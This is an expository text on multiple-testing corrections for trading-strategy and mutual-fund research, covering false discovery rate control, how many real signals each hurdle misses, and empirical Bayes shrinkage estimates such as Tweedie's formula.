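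In the counterexample, 96% of the signals are null and a single common factor affects every signal. The null signals move with the factor and the real ones move against it. When the factor takes a rare extreme value, it pushes null t-statistics away from zero and real ones toward zero, which adds false discoveries and removes true ones. With *q* at 1%, the FDR exceeds 1.04% once the number of signals is large enough.

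That excess is tiny, but Lei (2026) found larger ones in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*. For two-sided tests, the FDR can reach at least 1.36 times the limit when *q* is 1%, 1.26 times at 5% and 1.21 times at 10%. For one-sided tests with some negative correlations, the FDR can reach at least 1.62 times the limit at 5%. The inflation grows without bound as *q* approaches zero, though very slowly.

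The old simulations were therefore wrong in principle, but the largest error found so far is small. A researcher aiming for 5% would have to run Benjamini-Hochberg at a little under 4% to guard against the worst two-sided example found so far. For 29,314 strategies, applying Theorem 1.3 amounts to running it at less than 0.5%. Nobody has proved that Lei's examples are the worst possible, though Lei conjectures that they are, in the limit of small *q*.

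Shang and Guo have proved that for a broad class of normally distributed statistics, the inflation stays bounded as the number of tests grows. The signals must have an order in which correlations fade with distance, as they do along a genome, and trading strategies have no obvious order of this kind. The bound is also loose. With 10,000 signals, all null, and *q* at 5%, it allows an FDR of roughly 15 times the limit in the cases they computed, compared with 9.8 times under Theorem 1.3.

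Storey's procedure has another weakness when signals are correlated. If luck spreads the null t-statistics widely, more of them clear the hurdle and fewer are near zero. The estimated null share then falls, which lowers the hurdle when it should rise. *Controlling False Discovery Rates under Cross-Sectional Correlations* reports simulations in which Storey's procedure exceeded its FDR target under correlation while Benjamini-Hochberg stayed within it. In one setting, the FDR was 8.7% for Storey's procedure and 1.4% for Benjamini-Hochberg. The searches were small, with an average of about nine discoveries for Storey's procedure in that setting, so the results are only a rough guide to a search with tens of thousands of strategies, but they are a good reason not to assume that Storey's hurdle will keep the FDR within its target.

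### The average and the single data set

Correlation between signals affects the FDP of any one search much more than it affects the average FDP. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, simulated 10,000 signals, 90% of them null, with *q* at 10%. When the signals were independent, the average FDP was 9%, as expected, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points across data sets. With a typical correlation of 0.1 between signals, the average was still 9%, but the standard deviation rose to about 5 points, so an FDP of 4% or 14% would not have been unusual.

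The average is stable because the procedure partly corrects for correlated luck. When correlated luck spreads out the null t-statistics, false discoveries increase, but total discoveries usually increase as well. The hurdle then falls to a level where the extra spread inflates the null tail by a smaller proportion. This correction works only on average. A researcher with one history of stock returns has one draw of correlated luck, and can't tell from the FDR whether the share of false discoveries in that draw is above or below the average.

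Basu, Saretto and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Controlling the False Discovery Exceedance*, give the extreme example of a procedure that makes no discoveries in half of all data sets and has a false discovery proportion (FDP) of 20% in the other half. Its FDR, which is the average FDP, is exactly 10%, yet whenever it makes any discoveries, 20% of them are false. Basu and colleagues also simulated 5,000 independent tests, with real effects in 20% of them, using a procedure that holds the FDR at 10%. The FDP was above 10% in about half of the runs, as one would expect when its average is 10%.

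One response is to estimate the false discovery proportion (FDP), the share of discoveries that are false, in a particular data set. Sun does this by fitting the distribution of the correlated noise. On 1,000 realistic simulated data sets, the estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the true FDP. The other response is to use a stricter form of control.

### Limiting the chance of a bad list

Romano and Wolf (2007), in *Control of generalized error rates in multiple testing*, developed methods that limit the probability of a high FDP. The researcher chooses a tolerable proportion, *p*\*, and a small probability, *q*\*, and the hurdle must satisfy

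Pr(FDP > *p*\*) ≤ *q*\*

With both set at 5%, at least 95% of searches would produce a list in which no more than 5% of the discoveries are false. The method builds on the idea of tolerating a few errors, from the end of the previous section:

1. Start with *k* = 1. Set a hurdle with the bootstrap from the previous section, but record the *k*th-largest absolute t-statistic in each artificial history instead of the largest. This leaves at most a 5% chance of *k* or more false discoveries.
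2. Count the signals beyond the hurdle. If *k* divided by one more than this count is above *p*\*, stop and accept those signals.
3. Otherwise, raise *k* by one and repeat, which gives a lower hurdle.

With *p*\* at 5%, the method moves beyond *k* = 1 only if at least 19 signals clear the first hurdle. If fewer do, a single error could push the share of false discoveries above 5%, and the method is no more lenient than the bootstrap control of the FWER.

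Romano and Wolf also lower each hurdle by setting aside signals that have already passed. Up to *k* − 1 of those could be false, so the full method has to check every possible set of *k* − 1 of them. With 1,000 discoveries and *k* = 4, there are 166 million such sets. Chen and Dim skip this refinement when there are more than 100 sets. Skipping it keeps the guarantee but can leave the hurdle higher than under the full method.

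Chen and Dim use a simulation to show how this differs from controlling the FDR. They generated 2,000 artificial data sets, each with 29,000 independent strategies, from their estimates for accounting strategies that weight stocks by market value, based on returns from 1964 to 1983. With a hurdle of 3.0, the FDP averaged about 5%, so the hurdle controlled the FDR at roughly that level. But in one data set in twenty, the FDP was above 7%. A researcher who wants at most a 5% chance of an FDP above 5% therefore needs a higher hurdle.

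The strategies in this simulation were independent, so the FDP varied only because the number of discoveries was limited. Correlation between them would make it vary more. If the standard deviation of the FDP were 3 percentage points, in line with Sun's results for a typical correlation of 0.1, the FDP would exceed 7% in about a quarter of data sets.

Chen and Dim describe the method as controlling "the tail risk of a tail risk", and argue that it makes sense only if choosing a null strategy would be a catastrophe. Harvey and colleagues, who favour much stricter hurdles than Chen and Dim do, also thought it suited insurance and risk management better than the study of stock returns. Tarun Chordia, Amit Goyal and Alessio Saretto nevertheless recommended it for trading strategies in 2020, with both limits at 5%. Even in Chen and Dim's simulation, where the strategies are independent, meeting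 those limits would require cutting the average FDP from 5% to about 3%.

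## How many real signals each hurdle loses

A hurdle loses few real signals if they are strong and most of them if they are weak. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 independent signals, of which 8,000 are null and 2,000 are real, and each real signal has an expected t-statistic of 2. A long-short strategy with a true mean return of 3.6% a year and an annual standard deviation of 8% has an expected t-statistic of about 2 after 20 years. The table shows the average number of signals that clear each hurdle, calculated with the normal distribution.

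| Rule | Hurdle | Real signals found | Null signals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.96 | 1,030 | 400 |
| Storey, 10% | 2.75 | 450 | 47 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 5% | 3.28 | 200 | 8 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 4.56 | 10 | 0.04 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli, 1% | 5.32 | 2 | almost none |

The last hurdle applies to a signal when no other signal passes. Benjamini-Yekutieli finds about two of the 2,000 real signals on average, and none in about a third of data sets.

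Some correction is clearly useful, because 28% of the signals that clear the 1.96 hurdle are null. But the stricter hurdles remove far more real signals than null ones. Moving from no correction to Benjamini-Hochberg removes about 390 null signals and 830 real ones. Moving from Benjamini-Hochberg to Bonferroni removes the last eight null signals and about 190 more real ones.

The signals between two hurdles are the ones that the stricter rule gives up. If each real strategy truly earns 3.6% a year, those groups look like this:

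| Distance of t-statistic from zero | Real | Null | Share real | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 to 2.75 | 581 | 353 | 62% | 2.2% a year |
| 2.75 to 3.28 | 249 | 39 | 87% | 3.1% a year |
| 3.28 to 4.56 | 192 | 8 | 96% | 3.4% a year |

An investor who uses Bonferroni rejects all three groups, including one in which 96% of the strategies are real. A correction can therefore work as designed and still reject groups that go on to earn good returns. Even a signal that just misses the Benjamini-Hochberg hurdle has a 92% chance of being real.

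### Strength matters more than the choice of correction

Using 40 years of returns instead of 20 would raise the expected t-statistic of each real signal from 2 to 2.8. Benjamini-Hochberg would then find about 1,040 of the 2,000 real signals instead of 200. Its hurdle would fall to 2.8, because real signals would make up more of the large t-statistics. Bonferroni, whose hurdle would not change, would find about 80.

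Real signals vary in strength, which the example ignores. Suppose their expected t-statistics follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. With 20 years of data, Bonferroni would find about 80 instead of 10, and Benjamini-Hochberg about 320 instead of 200, because some signals would be very strong. The missed signals would be weaker on average than those found, so a count of missed discoveries would overstate the loss in returns.

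The corrections do much better with a few strong signals. Suppose 9,900 of the 10,000 signals are null, and the other 100 have an expected t-statistic of 6. Without a correction, a researcher would find all 100 real signals along with 495 null ones, so most of the discoveries would be false. Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% keeps 99 of the real signals and only five null ones. Bonferroni keeps 92 real signals and Benjamini-Yekutieli at 1% keeps 94, both with almost no null ones. Benjamini-Yekutieli now keeps more real signals than Bonferroni because its cutoff relaxes as discoveries accumulate.

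### Power in simulated stock strategies

Stock strategies probably fall between these two populations. Chordia, Goyal and Saretto (2018), in *Anomalies and Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, measured what the corrections would miss in data resembling their own. They built 2,385,778 trading signals from 156 accounting variables and tested them on US stock returns from 1972 to 2015. Nearly all the signals had the form (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/*x*₃, where each *x* is an accounting variable, such as total debt or cash.

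They judged the strategies mainly on alpha, the part of a strategy's average return that its exposure to known factors does not explain. Their main model had six factors, including the overall market, company size and recent price momentum.

Nobody knows which of the 2.4 million strategies have a real alpha, so Chordia and colleagues first tried the corrections on simulated returns. Each simulation had 10,000 strategies and 500 months, with factor returns and noise that matched the real data. In one set of simulations, 5% of the strategies had a real alpha, half of them +0.5% a month and half -0.5%, and the rest had none. The expected t-statistic of a real alpha was about 3.7 in absolute value.

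The table shows the share of real alphas that each procedure found, with the expected false discoveries subtracted from the reported rejection rates. Every procedure used a 5% error limit. "Romano-Wolf" is the method that limits the chance of a high false discovery proportion.

| Procedure | 5% of strategies real | 50% of strategies real |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 35% | 36% |
| Holm | 35% | 36% |
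| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 49% | 66% |
| Romano-Wolf | 58% | 86% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 66% | 84% |

With more than 40 years of simulated data, Bonferroni missed almost two thirds of the real alphas when the true alpha was 0.5% a month, or 6% a year, which is large by the standards of this literature. When the true alpha was 1% a month, it missed about 8%.

As the share of real strategies rose from 5% to 50%, the Benjamini-Hochberg hurdle fell from 3.14 to 2.30 and the Romano-Wolf hurdle from 3.46 to 2.21. Chordia and colleagues call these two methods adaptive for this reason and recommend them over the others. Holm's procedure can also adapt, but its hurdle barely moved.

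Another test varied the size of the search from 1,000 strategies to a million, with 5% of them real each time. The share of real alphas that Bonferroni found fell from about 42% to 20%. Benjamini-Hochberg's share stayed at about two thirds, and Romano-Wolf's rose slightly.

### What passed in the real data

For the real strategies, Chordia and colleagues excluded very small companies and stocks priced below three dollars, and weighted the rest by market value. They tested each strategy's alpha. They also ran a regression across all stocks each month to see whether the signal predicted returns after accounting for six other characteristics, then tested whether the signal's average coefficient was zero.

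| Procedure | Alpha hurdle | Strategies passing | Regression hurdle | Strategies passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.96 | 30.4% | 1.96 | 39.3% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 2.69 | 14.4% | 2.47 | 27.2% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.79 | 2.67% | 3.12 | 16.3% |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 4.05 | 1.6% | 3.57 | 10.8% |
| Bonferroni | 5.62 | 0.02% | 5.62 | 1.1% |

Benjamini-Hochberg and Romano-Wolf had similar power in the simulations, but in the real data more than five times as many strategies passed Benjamini-Hochberg as Romano-Wolf on alpha. Every pair of simulated strategies had the same correlation, between zero and 6%, while the real correlations were more complicated. Chordia and colleagues relied more on Romano-Wolf because it takes these correlations from the data. Romano-Wolf also sets a more demanding target.

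They then added economic requirements. In a smaller set of 12,239 strategies, 3,621 had alphas that cleared the conventional hurdle. Only 568 of these also passed the regression test, and only 15 of the 568 had a Sharpe ratio above the stock market's, which was about 0.4 a year. These requirements may suit someone looking for a single outstanding strategy, but they are too demanding for building a portfolio, because a strategy with a lower Sharpe ratio than the market can still improve a portfolio if its returns are mostly unrelated to the market's.

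### Were 91% of the discoveries luck?

The 2018 draft concluded that up to 91% of the conventional discoveries on alpha were lucky. Of all the strategies, 30.36% cleared the conventional hurdle of 1.96 and 2.67% cleared the Romano-Wolf hurdle, so 91% of those that cleared the first failed the second (1 − 2.67/30.36). This figure assumes that every strategy between the two hurdles was lucky.

This inference fails in the 10,000-signal example, where we know which signals are real, because a real signal can fail a strict test. About 1,430 signals clear 1.96, and about 210 of them also clear the Benjamini-Hochberg hurdle. Counting the rest as lucky would make 85% of the conventional discoveries lucky, or 99% with the Bonferroni hurdle, when the true figure is 28%.

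The supposedly lucky share also depends on which correction the researcher picks. It was about half when Chordia and colleagues used Benjamini-Hochberg on the same alphas, even though the number of null strategies in the data had not changed.

The draft's figure is much closer to an upper bound on false discoveries than a lower one, since it assumes that none of the strategies between the hurdles are real. The draft at one point calls it a lower bound because the corrected list may contain errors too. A better upper bound is the ratio in the Benjamini-Hochberg formula, here 5% divided by 30.36%, so at most about 16% of those discoveries should be false on average. *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true* (Chen, 2022) uses this kind of bound.

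The 16% figure depends on the alpha t-statistics of null strategies following the normal curve, but correlated luck could push more of them past 1.96 in one particular history. Chordia and colleagues checked this with 1,000 bootstrap histories in which every alpha was zero but the strategies still moved together. In the real data, the top 1% of strategies had t-statistics above 4.03. In the bootstrap histories, that cutoff averaged 2.35 and never reached 4.03, so correlated luck can't explain the large alphas.

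However, the bootstrap comparison can't show how many strategies are real. In simulations where 5% of strategies had a real alpha, one way of reading the comparison gave an estimate as high as 32%. A few real strategies stretch the tails of the whole distribution, so strategies with no real alpha but moderately high t-statistics also look unusual.

Before any adjustment for factors, only about 5% of the strategies had average returns with t-statistics beyond 1.96, which is what luck alone would produce. A strategy can have a large alpha even if it earns nothing. For example, if it holds cheap stocks and cheap stocks in general did well, a zero return is less than its factor exposure would predict, so its alpha is negative. The evidence for hundreds of thousands of real signals therefore depends on the six-factor model describing expected returns well. For an investor who cares about the average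 returns of these value-weighted strategies, there may have been few real signals for the corrections to miss.

The published version of the study, *Anomalies and False Rejections* (Goyal, Chordia and Saretto, 2020), estimates that 45.3% of discoveries would be false if researchers ignored multiple testing, down from 91%. It combines the random strategies with strategies that survived the publication process, to infer what researchers could have studied. The two figures therefore describe different sets of strategies, and the drop isn't purely a correction. The hurdles changed much less, from 3.79 to 3.84 for alphas and from 3.12 to 3.38 for the regressions.

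An error rate of 45.3% would be a strong reason to distrust a t-statistic of 2, but it would also mean that more than half of the conventional discoveries were real. A hurdle of 3.84 would reject many of those real signals, because a signal with an expected t-statistic of 3 would clear it only about 20% of the time.

### How many fund managers have skill?

The same problem affects the search for good mutual funds. A fund's alpha after fees is its return after fees minus the return on a mix of benchmark portfolios with similar risks. In 2010, Laurent Barras, Olivier Scaillet and Russ Wermers used Storey's method to estimate that 75% of US equity funds had a true alpha of zero, 24.4% had a negative one and only 0.6% had a positive one. Other economists widely cited the result as evidence that fund managers have almost no skill.

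Storey's method here estimates the share of funds with zero alpha by doubling the share of p-values above 0.5, because half of all zero-alpha funds should have a p-value that high. But a fund with a modest alpha and a noisy record often does too, so it is mistaken for a zero-alpha fund, and the doubling makes this error larger.

Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, show how serious this can be with a short calculation:

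1. A typical fund's return has a standard deviation of about 5% a month, and the benchmarks explain about 80% of the variance.
2. With 384 months of data, the standard error of its alpha is about 0.115% a month, or 1.4% a year.
3. A fund with a true alpha of 2% a year, positive or negative, therefore has a p-value above 0.5 about 20% of the time.
4. Doubling this figure means that the method classifies about 40% of such funds as having zero alpha.

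The simulations in the 2010 study gave every fund a 384-month record, but most funds have much shorter records, averaging about 180 months. With realistic record lengths, Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou found that the method misclassified 90% of funds with alphas of plus or minus 1% a year, 65% of those with alphas of 2% and 30% of those with alphas of 3.5%.

In one simulated population of funds, only 6.25% had zero alpha, while 86.25% trailed their benchmarks by 1% a year and 7.5% beat them by 1%. Even with 384 months of data, the false discovery rate method estimated that 80% had zero alpha and almost none had positive alpha. Adding more funds didn't help, because the method made the same error on those too. For alphas this small, even 200 years of monthly returns weren't enough for an accurate estimate.

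They also point to an inconsistency in the original results. Fund expenses average about 1% a year, so a fund with zero alpha after expenses normally has a positive alpha before them. If 75% of funds have zero alpha after expenses, at least 75% should have a positive alpha before expenses, but the method estimated only 10%.

The criticism is that the original estimates could have come from an industry in which most funds have zero alpha, or from one in which most have alphas too small for the test to detect. This doesn't prove that many managers beat the market after fees. In the example above, most of the misclassified funds were bad ones.

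In a reply, Barras, Scaillet and Wermers reproduced the bias but found that it was much smaller with other parameter values they considered reasonable. They also found that the method performed well when they extended the data to 2018. The short calculation helps explain why the two teams reached such different conclusions, because a modest change in the assumed noise has a large effect on the bias. With 180 months of data, a fund with an alpha of 2% has about a 65% chance of being misclassified if the benchmarks explain 80% of the variance in its returns. If they explain 90%, the chance falls to about 42%, which is still high.

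A newer approach uses information other than past returns. In *Mutual Funds' Conditional Performance Free of Data Snooping Bias*, Hsu, Kyriakou and colleagues (2024) let the estimated share of zero-alpha funds vary with a characteristic such as fees or fund size. A fund in a group with many good funds then faces a lower hurdle than a fund in a group with fewer. In simulations, this raised power by up to about 30% over earlier methods while keeping the FDR under control. Portfolios of the selected funds earned alphas of 0.17% to 1.1% a year, depending on the characteristic, and all beat the portfolio selected by the earlier method.

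### Estimating the misses directly

A researcher can count false discoveries and misses in a simulation because the truth is known there. Harvey and Liu (2020), in *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics*, adapt real data so that they can do the same. Campbell Harvey and Yan Liu are two of the three economists who proposed the t-statistic hurdle of 3.0. Their new method uses two rounds of bootstrapping:

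1. Assume that some fraction of the strategies, say 10%, are real.
2. Draw months at random from the historical returns and rank the strategies by their t-statistics in this resampled history. Treat the top 10% as real.
3. Go back to the original returns. Shift the returns of the chosen strategies so that their averages match those in the resampled history, and shift all the others so that they average zero. The result is a data set that has the original noise and correlations, but in which the researcher knows which strategies are real.
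4. Draw new histories from this data set, apply a correction to each one, and count the false discoveries and the misses.
5. Repeat the whole process with new draws and average the results.

The researcher can then find the hurdle that gives a chosen FDR and see how many real signals it would miss. The researcher can also set the hurdle by the ratio of misses to false discoveries, for an investor who considers one kind of error worse than the other.

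Harvey and Liu applied this to Eugene Fama and Kenneth French's 2010 test, which bootstrapped fund returns to see whether any funds had skill. Even when a substantial fraction of funds truly outperformed by a large amount, the test was often likely to find no fund with alpha, so its failure to find skill was weak evidence that skill was absent.

The method depends on what fraction of strategies the researcher assumes are real. Harvey and Liu suggest choosing this fraction by looking at how many strategies pass the conventional hurdle. In one of their data sets, about 22% had t-statistics above 2, and they reason that the real fraction is probably lower because some of those must have passed by luck. This reasoning can fail when power is low. In the 10,000-signal example, 20% of signals are real but only 14% clear 1.96, because more real signals miss the hurdle than false ones clear it.

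Data mining bias may also overstate the strength of the strategies assumed to be real. In the 10,000-signal example, the top 2,000 signals have t-statistics that average about 2.4 in absolute value before any resampling, while the real signals have an expected t-statistic of 2. A researcher who used the higher figure would overestimate the test's power and underestimate how many real signals it misses. Still, a procedure that roughly estimates the misses is more informative than one that ignores them.

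### Factors that the model leaves out

Some of the noise that hides real signals comes from factors missing from the benchmark model. Giglio, Liao and Xiu (2021), in *Thousands of Alpha Tests*, study this problem in hedge funds, whose returns remain highly correlated even after adjusting for the standard factors. If investors earn a premium for bearing an omitted factor's risk, that premium appears as alpha in funds with no skill. Fluctuations in the factor also increase the standard error of each alpha, which makes real alphas harder to detect. And because many funds are exposed to the same factor, the errors in their estimated alphas are correlated, so the share of false discoveries varies more from one data set to another.

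Omitting a factor can cause a large loss of power. Suppose a strategy's returns have a standard deviation of 8%, and the omitted factor accounts for half their variance. Controlling for the factor would lower the standard deviation to 5.7% and, if the alpha stayed the same, raise the expected t-statistic from 2 to 2.8. Doubling the length of the record would raise it by the same amount, and in the 10,000-signal example that allowed Benjamini-Hochberg to find five times as many real signals.

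Giglio and colleagues estimate the missing factors from the funds' own returns, by finding patterns that many funds share. More than 70% of the possible monthly returns are missing because funds open and close, so they use the shared patterns to fill these gaps. They then recalculate each fund's alpha and apply Benjamini-Hochberg. They don't use Bonferroni or Benjamini-Yekutieli because they consider both too conservative for thousands of funds.

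They also remove the worst funds before the final step. They are looking only for positive alphas, and a fund with an extremely negative t-statistic has almost no chance of having one. Keeping such funds would only raise the Benjamini-Hochberg hurdle for the others. With 2,000 funds and 200 months of returns, this cautious screen removes only those with t-statistics below about −4.6.

Giglio and colleagues removed shared noise before testing hedge funds for skill. With an FDR limit of 5%, their procedure identified more skilled funds than the other methods they tried. The selected funds also earned higher alphas out of sample, even though the portfolios contained more funds and more money. Removing the noise therefore let them find more real alphas without raising the limit on false ones.

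## Estimating each signal's strength instead of testing it

Each correction so far tests only whether a signal passes a threshold. An investor usually wants a number instead, such as the return to expect from a strategy whose measured return is 5.4% a year. Empirical Bayes shrinkage provides this estimate by pulling each measured effect toward the group average, by an amount that depends on the spread of all the measured effects.

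### Learning from the other cases

Bayes' rule can remove the expected luck from a measurement only if the researcher knows how true effects vary across the population the signal came from. Researchers usually don't know this, but Robbins (1956), in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*, pointed out that a researcher with many similar problems can learn what is needed from the measurements themselves.

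Robbins's formula for counts shows how. Suppose each of an insurer's drivers has an unknown long-run rate of claims, and claims arrive at random at that rate. For drivers with *x* claims last year, the average true rate is about

(*x* + 1) × number of drivers with *x* + 1 claims ÷ number of drivers with *x* claims

If 1,000 drivers had one claim and 300 had two, the estimate for a driver with one claim is 2 × 300 ÷ 1,000, or 0.6 claims a year. The insurer doesn't have to guess how claim rates vary, because it can use the other drivers' records.

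Shrinkage also arose separately in the work of Charles Stein and Willard James, who proved by 1961 that, for three or more normally distributed measurements with equal noise, shrinking them all toward zero gives a lower expected total squared error than leaving them unchanged, whatever the true values are. In the 1970s, Efron and Morris's *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* explained this rule as a form of empirical Bayes and applied it to baseball.

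Bradley Efron retells the baseball example in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*. After 45 attempts each in the 1970 season, 18 players had batting averages from .156 to .400. Shrinkage narrowed this range to .242 to .294. The shrunken averages predicted the players' averages over the rest of the season with a total squared error 72% lower than that of the raw averages.

### The normal case

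For trading signals, the simplest version of the method assumes that true effects follow a normal curve centred on zero.

1. Measure each signal's true effect in standard errors, so that it equals the signal's expected t-statistic. Call it *μ*, and let its variance across signals be *A*.
2. Luck adds an unrelated error with a variance of 1, so the measured t-statistics have a variance of *A* + 1.
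3. With normal curves, the expected value of *μ* given *t* is a straight line through zero. Its slope is the covariance of *μ* and *t* divided by the variance of *t*, which is *A*/(*A* + 1).
4. This slope equals 1 − 1/(*A* + 1). The researcher can't observe *A*, but can observe the variance of the t-statistics, which is *A* + 1.

The estimate is therefore

estimated true effect = [1 − 1/variance of the t-statistics] × measured t-statistic

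If the variance is 4, the multiplier is 0.75 and a t-statistic of 3 becomes 2.25. With 20 years of data and a standard deviation of 8% a year, a measured return of 5.4% becomes about 4.0%. These estimates are averages over signals with equally good measured results. A single signal's true effect, in t-statistic units, has a standard deviation of about 0.87 around 2.25, so it could easily be much weaker or stronger, but the chance that it is below zero is only about 0.5%.

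In the earlier comparison of 29,314 strategies, whose t-statistics also had a variance of 4, both Benjamini-Yekutieli and Bonferroni would reject this signal.

If the variance is 1, luck alone explains the spread, so the multiplier is zero and every estimate becomes zero, however large the t-statistic. An estimated variance can fall slightly below 1 by chance, and the researcher then sets the multiplier to zero. So the method can be stricter than any hurdle when the whole pool looks like noise.

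### Why a larger search can help

A researcher with few signals can't estimate their spread accurately. Adding signals from the same population improves that estimate, and so improves the estimate of each signal's strength. The table shows this for a signal with a t-statistic of 4, assuming the signals are independent and the true variance of the t-statistics is 4. The last column gives the shrunken estimate if the measured variance is one standard error too low or too high.

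| Signals tested | Bonferroni hurdle | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.2 |
| 200 | 3.7 | 2.9 to 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 2.99 to 3.01 |

The signal passes the Bonferroni test in the two smaller searches and fails it in the largest. Its shrunken estimate stays near 3 in all three and becomes more precise as the searches get larger.

Chen and Zimmermann (2018), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, make this argument about finance. Running many tests creates more chances for lucky findings, but it also provides information that a single test lacks. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, whose Bayesian model is discussed later, also favour shrinkage.

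Having to estimate the spread adds little error even in modest searches. For *N* signals, Efron gives the expected squared error as 1 + 2/(*N* × *A*) times what it would be if *A* were known. The increase is 20% with ten signals and *A* = 1, and less than 0.01% with 10,000 signals and *A* = 3.

Shrunken estimates also need no further correction when a researcher picks the best ones, provided the model of true effects is right for the whole pool. The estimate for a signal with a t-statistic of 4 already averages over the true effects that could have produced a 4, including small ones helped by luck, so it doesn't change when that signal turns out to be the largest of 10,000.

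### Tweedie's formula

A normal curve is often a poor description of true effects. In many searches most signals are null and a few are strong. Tweedie's formula handles any distribution of true effects, as long as the luck is normal:

expected true effect = *t* + slope of log *f* at *t*

Here *f* is the density of all the t-statistics, roughly the height of their histogram. If the histogram falls steeply at *t*, there are many more signals just below *t* than just above it, so a signal measured at *t* has probably had good luck, and the negative slope pulls the estimate down. If the histogram is a normal curve with variance *V*, the slope of log *f* is −*t*/*V*, which gives the earlier formula.

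Robbins credited the idea to M. C. K. Tweedie. *Polynomial Log-Marginals and Tweedie's Formula* (2025) mentions a case for naming it after the astronomer Arthur Eddington instead, since a version appeared in Frank Dyson's 1926 work.

Tweedie's formula can give a very different estimate from one that assumes the true effects follow a normal curve. *Computer Age Statistical Inference* (Efron and Hastie, 2016) applies the formula to a study that compared the activity of 6,033 genes in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 without. The highest score, on the same scale as a t-statistic, was 5.29. The normal assumption would multiply every score by 0.22 and reduce this one to about 1.2, while Tweedie's formula reduces it only to 4.03. Most of the genes are probably null, so applying the same factor to every gene shrinks the exceptional one too much.

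A gene with a score of 3.5 has an estimated effect of 1.96, which is an average over all genes with that score. Efron and Hastie estimate that about 15% of them are null and the other 85% have true effects averaging about 2.3. Bonferroni would discard a gene with this score, since its hurdle for 6,033 tests is about 4.5.

Efron and Hastie also checked whether the formula removes selection bias. They simulated 100 data sets of 1,000 cases each, with mostly small true effects and a few large ones, and kept the 20 highest scores from each set. On average, the raw scores were too high by about one standard error. The corrected scores' errors centred on zero and were no more spread out than the raw scores' errors. The simulated noise was independent and exactly normal, so real data are a harder test.

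Chen and Dim reach the same kind of estimate by modelling the true effects directly. They divide their strategies into six families by data source (accounting ratios, past returns or ticker symbols) and portfolio weighting (equal or value). They model the true effects in each family as a mixture of two normal curves, which allows for a few very strong signals or for more strong signals on one side of zero than the other. Each year, they refit the mixtures to the previous 20 years of returns and use Bayes' rule to calculate each strategy's expected true effect. They then multiply this by the strategy's standard error to get a predicted return.

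### When the raw ranking is good enough

As noted earlier, correcting for luck can change the size of every estimate without changing which strategies rank highest. Chen and Dim's Proposition 1 states the exact conditions for this, when both rankings select the same number of strategies:

- Luck is normal, with the same standard error for every strategy.
- All the strategies above the hurdle come from families that share one distribution of true performance, and true performance varies within that distribution.

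The proof differentiates Tweedie's formula with respect to measured performance. The derivative equals the variance of the true effect given the measurement, divided by the squared standard error. A variance can't be negative, and the second condition rules out zero, so the shrunken estimate always rises with measured performance and both rank the signals in the same order.

The size of the estimates still matters. If the strategy with a measured return of 5.4% a year cost 4.5% a year to trade, an investor who relied on the raw figure would expect a profit, but the shrunken estimate of 4.0% implies a loss.

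Using t-statistics meets the first condition, but the second can still fail. A signal with a t-statistic of 3 from a family with a variance of 4 has an estimate of 2.25, while a signal with a t-statistic of 4 from a family with a variance of 1.25 has an estimate of only 0.8. Ranking by t-statistic therefore puts the worse signal first. Differences in record length can cause the same error, because expected t-statistics grow with the number of years and so spread out more among strategies with long histories.

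The ranking can also fail when a researcher counts large negative t-statistics as discoveries and reverses those trades. If a family's true effects average −1 instead of zero, with a variance of 3, the shrunken estimate is 2.0 for a t-statistic of 3 and −2.5 for a t-statistic of −3. The two signals tie on absolute t-statistic, but the negative one has the larger estimated effect.

### Unlike signals in one pool

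A researcher who uses other signals to estimate one signal's strength must decide which ones to include, a question Efron puts as "Which others?" Suppose a researcher pools equal numbers of accounting signals, whose t-statistics have a variance of 4, and ticker signals, which are all null and have a variance of 1. The pooled variance is 2.5, so the normal formula multiplies every t-statistic by 0.6. A t-statistic of 3 becomes 1.8 in both groups, when it should be 2.25 for an accounting signal and zero for a ticker signal.

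Tweedie's formula is more flexible but doesn't solve this problem. It would give 2.1 for both, which is correct for the average signal at that level, because about 94% of them are accounting signals, but badly wrong for the ticker signals. Only the label separates the two groups, and the formula doesn't use it.

Efron and Hastie found the same problem in a brain-scan study that compared six dyslexic children with six others at 15,443 locations. When they compared each location with the whole brain, 149 were at least 80% likely to show a real difference, and most of those were in one region where scores were high overall. When they compared the 4,653 locations in that region only with one another, 66 reached that level, and the data can't be used to determine which comparison is right.

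Chen and Dim fit each family separately, but very small families give poor estimates of their own spread. Morris (2008), in *Comment*, argued that empirical Bayes shouldn't be limited to cases that are interchangeable before anyone sees their results. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) extends Tweedie's formula to cases that aren't interchangeable by replacing the density of all the measurements with the density for cases that share the same known characteristics.

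Even within a sensible family, shrinkage can make the estimate for an exceptional case worse. Efron simulated ten measurements whose true values were between −0.8 and 1.9, except for one at 4. Normal shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 10.1 to 8.1 but raised the exceptional case's error from 1.1 to 2.0. A simple compromise is to limit the change in any estimate to one standard error. In the baseball data, this kept about 90% of the benefit of shrinkage and raised the prediction for Roberto Clemente, the leading hitter, from .294 to .334, closer to the .346 he batted for the rest of the season.

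### A badly fitted distribution

The normal formula shrinks strong signals far too much when there are only a few of them among thousands of null ones. In the earlier example of 9,900 null signals and 100 with an expected t-statistic of 6, the t-statistics have a variance of about 1.36. The formula would reduce a t-statistic of 6 to 1.6, although nearly every signal measured at 6 is real and the correct estimate is about 6. Even Bonferroni finds most of the 100 real signals in this example.

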